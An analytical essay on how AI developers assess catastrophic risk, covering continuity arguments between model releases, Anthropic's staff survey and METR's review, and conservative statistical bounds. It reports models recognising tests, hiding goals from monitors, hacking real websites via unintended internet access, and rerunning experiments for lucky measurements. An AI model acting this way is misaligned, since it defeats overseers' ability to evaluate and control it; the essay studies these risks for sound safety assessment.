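The argument from continuity weakened somewhat in April 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) relied less on continuity than before because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases. It said the argument still gave some evidence, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that the February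 claims it reviewed applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

In June Anthropic (2026) still rated the risk "very low" for its next model, Mythos 5. In August it raised the rating to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The August report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of that report, the continuity argument now depended on a separate claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. If the models do have these abilities, a lack of warning signs is much weaker evidence that the risk is low.

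The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes a passage that describes Model 2 as a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. If only the size of the step mattered, the argument should have been getting stronger again, but the risk rating got worse because of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty.

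### What the old and new models must have in common

Suppose ten lorries have crossed an old bridge safely and an eleventh is about to cross. If the bridge hasn't weakened, it can collapse only if this lorry is heavier than all the others. If the lorries arrived in random order, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the last one is the heaviest, so the risk of collapse is at most 1 in 11. If they queued from lightest to heaviest, the last one is certainly the heaviest, and the limit of 1 in 11 no longer applies. AI releases are closer to the second case, because companies tend to release models in roughly increasing order of capability.

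Statisticians call cases exchangeable if changing their order makes no difference to the probabilities. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if an assessor wrongly calls model *i* safe, and 0 otherwise. The old models and the new one are exchangeable with respect to this error if

P(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ₊₁)

stays the same however we shuffle the results among the models. Someone who learned that exactly one of eleven verdicts was wrong would then think the newest model no more likely than any other to be the one.

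Earlier models can be a good guide to the next model for some errors but not others. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes "hardcoded" tests, writing code that passed a particular test without solving the problem. Anthropic noticed this both before and after release, so it could reasonably expect its testing to reveal similar habits in the next model. That expectation is less reasonable for hidden goals, because a more capable model may hide them better.

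Nobody can be completely sure that a new model belongs with the old ones. Let *s* be the probability that it does, *f* the chance of failure if it does, and *g* the chance of failure if it doesn't. Then

chance of failure = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

This has the same form as the formula that Ord and colleagues used for arguments that may be flawed. A longer clean record lowers *f*, but does nothing to *g*. Here are the results if *g* is 20 percent:

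| Chance that the new model is like the old ones (*s*) | Risk if *f* is 1% | Risk if *f* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 10.0% |

At 90 percent, making the record a hundred times better removes less than a third of the risk, so an assessor in that position would do better to find out whether the models are alike.

Several things can make them different:

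- Abilities can jump. In October 2024 Anthropic accepted rough predictions in place of a formal safety margin for one kind of test, partly because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. Eighteen months later it had the leap to Mythos Preview.
- Training changes. Anthropic greatly expanded one kind of training for Opus 4.6, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Someone could also tamper with the training data of a model that was otherwise just like its predecessor.
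- People find new uses. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more independence than any earlier model, so it had opportunities to do harm that its predecessors lacked.
- Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was in a test about as much as Opus 4.5 did, and this had a moderate effect on its behaviour. A later model that was better at recognising tests could get better results without being any safer.

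Outsiders can't easily check how much a new model differs from the last. In February Anthropic described the differences between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as moderate, but it withheld some of the details from the public to protect its intellectual property, so readers have to rely partly on its word that the two models are similar.

### Lessons from self-driving cars

Companies that make self-driving cars often start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, studied when this is sound. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a new type of car is at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a fatality. Someone who was already 90 percent sure that the car was a hundred times safer than that would still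 need 69 million miles.

Bishop and colleagues therefore ask the easier question of how much further the cars can go before the chance of an accident exceeds some acceptable level. They call this distance the "confidence horizon". The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the method uses the most pessimistic assumption consistent with those beliefs and the record so far.

In an invented example, an assessor is 90 percent sure that the software in a fleet of cars has no fault that could cause an accident, and assumes the worst about the other 10 percent. The cars have driven 1 million kilometres without an accident.

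| Further distance | Highest chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 0.4% |
| 1 million km | 2.6% |
| 10 million km | 7.3% |

A company that accepts a risk of 2.6 percent can drive another million kilometres. If all goes well, it will have driven 2 million and can drive 2 million more at the same risk. These figures depend heavily on the belief the company started with. The ignorant observer imagined by Littlewood and Strigini would give the cars only an even chance of getting through the next million.

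A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. A horizon of 12 million kilometres lasts a year if the fleet drives 1 million a month, but less than four months if it starts at that rate and doubles every month. The same is true of an AI model whose use is growing fast, since the total use over its past safe months may be very small compared with its use in the months ahead.

Bishop and colleagues assume that every trip has the same chance of an accident. Replacing the software or sending the cars somewhere new can change that chance. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail. Earlier versions of the 737 had flown for decades, but the MAX had new flight-control software, which contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

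IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past safe use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this discards useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They suggest that assessors estimate the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one, and justify their estimate.

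Those reasons depend on the kind of change. Adding an independent safety monitor to a system almost never makes it less safe. Fixing known bugs usually helps but sometimes introduces new ones. A replacement built by better methods will probably be better, but even a good process can occasionally produce a bad one.

A new AI model is most like the replacement, and it has greater abilities to misuse. Newer models are not always better behaved. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on its overall measure of misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5. The older model's record is still some evidence about the new one, but assessors can't say how much without knowing how often a new generation has turned out worse.

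### The European rule

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a rule for borrowing an older model's safety assessment. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model with regard to a particular risk if:

1. it can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm
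2. the new model scores no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences
3. it knows of no change in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that would materially increase the risk

The company must also know the older model well and have no good reason to think its risk is unacceptable. If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in the independent outside evaluators that the code normally requires for that risk.

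This is much stricter than Anthropic's condition that the older model should not be dramatically less capable. In a test where researchers told models to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, Opus 4.6 did significantly better than earlier models. A company applying the European rule to the risk of losing control of a model would have trouble treating Opus 4.6 as equivalent to Opus 4.5. The rule suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model better than a new flagship.

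Treating each risk separately is sensible because a model might be no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking. But the less carefully a company looks for dangerous changes, the more easily it can meet the requirement to know of none.

### Ten safe models out of ten

So far the question has been whether the new model is likely to be safe. A separate question is whether an assessor could tell if it were unsafe, and a record made up entirely of safe models provides almost no evidence on this.

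Suppose an assessor has judged ten models safe, and all ten were. Someone who calls every model safe would be certain to have this record. A careful assessor who raises false alarms on 5 percent of safe models would have it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The perfect record is therefore slight evidence that the assessor calls every model safe. A listener who first thought the two kinds of assessor equally likely should now put the chance that this one is careful at 37 percent. After 20 safe models and no false alarms, that chance should be 26 percent.

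A single correct warning about a dangerous model would settle the matter, because a rubber stamp never gives one.

The continuity argument has the same weakness. Someone who reasons that each model is safe because it is much like the last will keep reaching that conclusion as long as the steps are small, even if one of those steps produces the first dangerous model. Their earlier correct judgments can't show that they would recognise a dangerous model, because none of the earlier models was dangerous.

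Researchers can fill this gap by planting problems for assessors to find. Anthropic did this with an AI system that checks for harmful actions when its staff use Claude for programming. The checker caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks, which is better evidence of how well it recognises danger than months without an alarm would be. But researchers had generated some of the material with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. Attacks by a newer model may be harder to catch, so this score, too, is a reliable guide to newer models only if their attacks are exchangeable with the simulated ones.

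### Mistakes that took months to find

A track record is also only as reliable as the search for mistakes. If reviewers find each error only 30 percent of the time, an assessor who got two out of ten verdicts wrong would have a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of appearing to have a perfect record.

Anthropic found a mistake like this in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for review.

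Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February report had not considered these platforms, and in August Anthropic changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Anyone who scored its assessors before then would have counted a rating the company no longer accepts. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

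Anthropic was also slow to notice what its models were doing online. According to the blogger thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review old transcripts. The blogger uses this to question Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would probably reveal a badly misaligned model.

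In another case, Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in the contractor platforms to get a key to models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web. The flaw gave access for several weeks, including about two weeks to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic closed the flaw the day it found out.

These incidents show that reports can be absent for ordinary reasons, such as a logging system that nobody knew was off, though none shows that a model had a secret long-term goal. If monitoring would expose a dangerous model with probability *d*, and never raises a false alarm about a safe one, then a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *d*) in favour of safety. This is 20 if *d* is 95 percent and 2 if *d* is 50 percent. If a listener initially puts the chance of danger at 10 percent, a clean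 record lowers it to about 0.6 percent in the first case and 5.3 percent in the second.

### When small steps are enough

Defenders of the continuity argument can reply that it is meant only for models that a company improves gradually and watches closely. Under those conditions, a dangerous tendency should show itself in some clumsy form before a model is good enough to hide it. Anthropic thinks a model at or below the level of Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to become a patient deceiver without clumsier failures along the way.

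The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose monitoring would expose a dangerous goal 90 percent of the time in one generation, 80 percent in the next and 60 percent in the one after, because the models get better at hiding it. If all three generations had the goal and detection in each were independent, monitoring would miss it in all three only 0.8 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4). A company that went straight to the last model would miss it 40 percent of the time.

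But the calculation fails if the goal first appears in the last model, since there was nothing to find in the earlier ones. It also fails if all three generations share a blind spot, such as a platform without logging.

Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden goals are hard to keep hidden. When Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a secret objective, it readily revealed the objective until they gave it intensive extra training not to. However, these experiments mostly used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4. In April, Anthropic said it had significantly less confidence in applying such findings to Mythos Preview because that model was so much more capable.

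The reply is therefore convincing when the new model is little better than the old one at the abilities that would let it cause harm or escape notice, when people use it in much the same way, and when the monitoring has caught planted problems of the kind that matter. A minor update to a model that customers already use for the same work could meet all three conditions. Opus 4.6 only partly met them because it was markedly better at acting without attracting attention, so its predecessor's record was some evidence but not enough on its own. The leap to Mythos Preview made that record even weaker evidence.

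Small steps can also add up. If each of ten successive models is 10 percent more capable than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as capable as the starting model, although no single step looked large. Assessors can guard against this by comparing each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that had a full assessment.

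## What happened when a release assessment rested on staff opinion?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could do the job of an Anthropic junior researcher. It had built tests for this, but most of them had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 staff members.

A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of stronger models, perhaps faster than people can make them safe. Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate an entry-level, remote research job. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make a detailed case that the model would not cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own.

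Anthropic prepared that case for Opus 4.6 anyway, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on such a difficult judgment. But the staff survey was also the main evidence for the February risk report's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

### Sixteen opinions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows that the tests could no longer settle much. In one test, a model has to make code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, and 427-fold with an experimental one. On a set of small research projects it scored 0.61, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it had reached the threshold. It fell short on a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an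 unfamiliar programming language.

Anthropic had surveyed its staff before. In November 2025, 18 people, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool Claude Code, each spent over two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, the survey would count as ruling out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. Two participants called Opus 4.5 a near-complete replacement, with caveats, but no participant thought it had crossed the threshold.

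For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such rule in advance. It asked a broader group of staff, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, whether better scaffolding and tools would probably turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Several of the last five had given other answers that didn't seem to fit. Some, for example, thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final count as 0 out of 16.

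That count was wrong. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

Anthropic acknowledged that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought that near-future models would very probably be able to cross the threshold.

### METR's objections

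In May 2026 METR published METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its "very low" rating. METR classed three kinds of problem as significant:

- **The answers on offer were too coarse.** The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who privately put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1 percent, so even perfectly calibrated staff could not have told Anthropic that the chance was very low.
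- **Staff may not be calibrated.** METR's own trial had found experienced programmers who believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR especially doubted that people could judge the most that better tools might get out of a model they hadn't used for long.
- **The argument had gaps.** A model might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while humans only chose the direction. That could greatly speed up AI progress without fully automating anyone's job. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for research in other dangerous fields, which METR thought was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for.

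METR classed the other problems as minor. Staff learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table containing the key question had a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged people towards low estimates. The sample was also small. Even if 18 percent of Anthropic's technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

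METR also classed the selective follow-up as minor. It worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

The follow-up may deserve more concern than that, even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose, using invented figures, that each member of staff independently answers "unlikely" 80 percent of the time if the model can't become a replacement, and 50 percent of the time if it can. The first answers, eleven "unlikely" against five, then favour "can't" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Someone who treated the final count as fifteen independent answers of "unlikely" would get a ratio of more than 1,100. A listener who started out 90 percent sure that the model can't become a replacement would end up 94 percent sure in the first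 case and 99.99 percent sure in the second.

The right figure is probably somewhere in between, because the follow-up did reveal misunderstandings. But Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers suggested a more capable model. By its account, all of them had misread the question or changed their minds, so some of the other eleven may well have done so too.

### Right, but on other evidence

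METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic also gave METR some unpublished evidence, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

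This distinction matters partly because Anthropic had to make its judgment in February, before anyone had months of public use to examine. Evidence from that use later reassured METR, but if Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the same evidence might have been reports of harm that had already happened.

Counting the survey as a success in a track record may give it too much credit, even though its conclusion seems to have been right. Its lowest option was "below 50 percent", so it would probably have given a similar result for a model with a 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold. METR's agreement supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic's staff can recognise a model that really could replace them.

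METR's review has its own limits. Under their agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants Anthropic's power limited to redactions in future. Public use is also an imperfect guide to automated AI research, since the first signs might well appear inside an AI company, where outsiders can't see them.

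### The judgment on Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later Anthropic had to make a similar judgment about Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. By then Anthropic had adopted a higher threshold. To meet it, a model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

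In the staff survey, which was still about entry-level researchers, one of the 18 respondents thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for one, and four thought there was a 50 percent chance it would after three months of scaffolding work, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not follow up with respondents this time. It suspected that the numbers would fall if it did, as they had for Opus 4.6. But it had followed up only on the worrying answers about that model, so the earlier drop couldn't show how many reassuring answers would also have changed.

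| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 18 |
| Thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher | 0 | 2 (first answers) | 1 |
| Thought it likely, or an even chance, within three months | – | 3 (first answers) | 4 |
| Typical estimate of productivity with the model | 2 times normal (median) | 2 times normal (median) | About 4 times normal (geometric mean) |

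If the five answers about Mythos Preview came from five different people, 28 percent of respondents gave a worrying answer, compared with 31 percent for Opus 4.6. Answers to the replacement question barely differed, even though the newer model had much better test results. This suggests that the question is poor at distinguishing between models of different ability, though the samples were small and neither model may have been near the threshold. Staff did notice a difference in their own productivity, reporting an average of four times normal. That would probably have failed the threefold limit that Anthropic set for Opus 4.5, but the company no longer used that rule. It argued that research progress also depends on computing power, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity boost roughly ten times as large.

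Anthropic now relied most on its experience of using Mythos Preview for everyday work, rather than on the survey. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision under its safety policy, judged that experience. The officer talked to employees, watched how research was going, and concluded that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers, particularly the senior ones. Anthropic considered this an informed decision but said it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

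An outsider therefore has to trust the officer's reading of other people's impressions. The officer may well have been right, and probably knew more about how Anthropic's staff used the model than any reviewer could. But Anthropic gave no scored record of the officer's earlier judgments.

Another part of the case was hard to check. Anthropic found that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the start of the faster period. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the change to advances by human researchers. It described the interviews as its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public, although it gave outside reviewers more detail.

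Anthropic said it held its conclusion about Mythos Preview "with less confidence than for any prior model". It published its next full risk report in August. The blogger thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of that report but had not.

### Anthropic's defence

It is reasonable for Anthropic to ask its staff, because they use the models every day on the kind of work in question and few outsiders have comparable experience. A separate look at how staff used Opus 4.6 found many real tasks that the model had failed but that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher. The company also acknowledged that reports from its own users are "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

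The follow-up is defensible too, because someone who says a model could replace a researcher, but also says it can't manage a week's work with help, has probably misunderstood one of the questions. It would have been better to check a random selection of the other answers as well, or to reword the question and ask everyone again.

Staff may also be inclined to overrate new models, which would make their doubts more convincing. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, several people claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. But Anthropic admits that it investigated only the claims of success, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

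The assessment's strongest defence is that it published specific failures. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial Mythos Preview had written, even though the user had twice asked it to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory answers to a technical question that a quick test would have settled. In the third, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of the same code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

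Readers can see that these are poor habits in a researcher without trusting anyone's confidence. But Anthropic picked the examples from reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model fails, or whether it could speed up research a great deal while people caught its mistakes. Anthropic said its staff had been trying to fix such problems for months, and that better prompting or tools would not generally solve them. That is a useful reason to expect the problems to persist, at least in the short term.

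### How much the survey was worth

When staff said in February that Opus 4.6 couldn't do their jobs, they were mostly reporting what they had seen. They gave it real work, found out fairly quickly whether it succeeded, and knew what the job involved. These conditions are close to those under which Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's intuition, so the staff's answers deserve substantial weight, especially where several people described the same weakness.

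In the survey, staff also had to say what the model could do after three months of improvements, which meant predicting the effect of tools that nobody had built yet. Their answers to this question deserve much less weight, because they had no scored record of such predictions and didn't understand the model's workings well enough to say which weaknesses came from the model and which from the software around it. That software could matter a lot, since a different scaffold had more than doubled the best result on the coding test.

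The staff's opinions give even less support to the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, because nobody asked them about that. Anthropic had to add its own assumptions about how much automation would be dangerous and whether AI research would give an early warning for other fields.

The forecasts about Opus 4.6 may never produce a useful track record either. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, less than three weeks after the first correction to the Opus 4.6 system card. They then had little reason to spend three months building better tools for Opus 4.6, so if it replaced no one by May, that would not show that the forecasters were right.

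METR recommended letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "below 1 percent". It also suggested more neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long each person had used the model. A larger sample would measure staff opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether that opinion was correct. Exact percentages would help more if Anthropic also asked staff to predict outcomes it could check within weeks, such as which of next month's research tasks the model will finish without help.

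## Do conservative bounds keep their weight when point estimates do not?

A point estimate is a single best number for a system's risk, such as "the chance of failure is one in a thousand". An expert who can't give one may still be willing to give a conservative bound, which is a cautious limit such as "the chance of failure is below one in a hundred".

An upper bound is at least as likely to be true as an estimate below it, because if the chance of failure is one in a thousand, it is also below one in a hundred. A bound can also require less knowledge. A traveller can often tell by lifting a suitcase that it weighs less than 23 kilograms, without knowing whether it weighs 14 or 17. The physicists who showed that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the air needed only an upper limit on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

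An expert's bound deserves more confidence than the same expert's point estimate. How much more depends on whether the expert left enough room for error. An expert who estimates the chance at one in a thousand, then multiplies by ten to be safe, is also guessing how wrong that estimate could be.

### How often ranges contain the truth

Psychologists have tested how well people judge their own uncertainty. They ask people for a low and a high estimate of some quantity, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and specify how sure they should be that the true value lies between the two. In an early study, Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), only about a third of the true values fell inside the ranges that people gave as 50 percent certain.

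Ranges given with high confidence are also unreliable. Ranges given as 90 percent certain typically contain the true value only 30 to 60 percent of the time. With ranges given as 98 percent certain, 20 to 45 percent of true values typically fall outside, instead of 2 percent. An upper bound on risk is like the top end of a 98 percent range. If half of the misses are above the top, a bound that should fail 1 percent of the time would fail 10 to 22 percent of the time.

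Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, concluded that people are overconfident mainly because they make their ranges too narrow, sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they should be. Expertise doesn't necessarily help. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego answered questions about both the industry and the university. When people knew the subject, their ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed about as often. Both groups had expected experts to be much less overconfident.

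Physicists have the same problem with measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones. The new values often fell outside the original error bars, even though careful scientists had published those error bars for colleagues to criticise.

People may give narrow ranges partly because they want to be informative, as *The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues. A passenger who asks when the train is due would rather hear "between ten and twenty past" than "some time today". Rewarding calibration doesn't solve this, because anyone can get a perfect record at 90 percent by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. The paper's explanation may be fair to the experts, but a regulator who takes their ranges at face value will still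 be misled.

Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the truth, instead of producing the range themselves. A regulator could therefore propose the limit and ask the expert how likely it is to hold. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks that psychological techniques like this might help a lot, but that no mathematical correction will work consistently.

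### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the official report on the accident, titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

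NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger and Columbia. If the managers had been right that the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39 percent. Even if the managers had allowed for a hundredfold error and claimed only that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more losses under that bound would still have been less than 1 percent.

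NASA officials could have used an existing track record. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might get the failure rate for these solid-fuel rockets below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. The officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

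Officials also claimed a safety margin that didn't exist. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints, to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that a bridge with a real safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than others.

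Real margins can also shrink over time. NASA's original rule certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice that long without failing. For the turbine blades in one fuel pump, the limit later became the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found cracks in one set. The previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds, so those cracks could have started well before the limit.

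### When the doubt is bigger than the bound

Even an honest bound may be worth less than it seems, because the expert is never completely sure of it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how much this matters for a safety system that might fail when someone needs it. Suppose an expert is 1 − *x* sure that the probability of failure is at most *y*, and won't say anything more. In the worst case, the probability is exactly *y* if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure could then be as high as

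*x* + (1 − *x*) × *y*

If the expert is 99 percent sure that the probability is at most 1 in 10,000, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0101. That is roughly a hundred times the bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt. A stricter bound would hardly help:

| Bound on the probability of failure | 90% sure | 99% sure | 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
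| 1 in 1,000 | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 1 in a million | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

As with an argument that might be flawed, lowering the expert's figure stops helping after a point. To support a figure of 1 in 1,000 with a bound of 1 in 10,000, the expert needs to be about 99.91 percent sure of the bound. To support a figure of 1 in 100,000, the expert needs to be more than 99.999 percent sure of a bound stricter than that figure. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

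People had used a less formal version of this reasoning in the early 1990s for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its designers wanted the software that shuts the reactor down to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. At one stage, people seemed to reason that they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, note that nobody had said how confident the assessors were or needed to be. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because they could rely more on a simpler backup system. Extensive testing after the reactor got its licence supported that figure.

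The formula may seem too harsh, since a carefully designed system is unlikely to fail every time. If the expert could rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the overall probability in the example would fall from about 0.0101 to 0.0002. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this in principle but say such a limit is harder to defend. The NASA managers, for example, were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

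Doubt also matters without the worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a nuclear safety system from a case study. Three were very doubtful. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that the probability of failure was below 1 in 100, but their answers implied an average probability of about 1 in 100. Even a small chance of a much higher failure probability can raise the average a lot, because the probability can be far above the best guess but can't be below zero.

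### What testing adds

Bishop and colleagues showed that a modest number of successful tests can remove much of the doubt. Their method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, also underlies the confidence horizon for self-driving cars. The analyst takes every complete set of beliefs consistent with what the assessor has stated, updates each one using the test results, and reports the worst answer.

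The results for a bound of 0.0005 look like this:

| Tests without a failure | Worst case if 90% sure at first | Worst case if 99% sure at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

Before testing, most of the worst case comes from the possibility that the system always fails, which a single success rules out. After 50 successes, the systems that contribute most to the remaining doubt are those that fail about once in 50 demands, which is often enough to matter but rare enough that they could have passed all 50 tests.

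No amount of testing gets the answer below 0.0005, because the assessor hasn't said how likely any lower figure is. The assessor could add a second, stricter bound, but Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging such extreme probabilities. They think experts would find it easier to judge the chance that a simple system has no faults, but few people would say that a large AI model has none.

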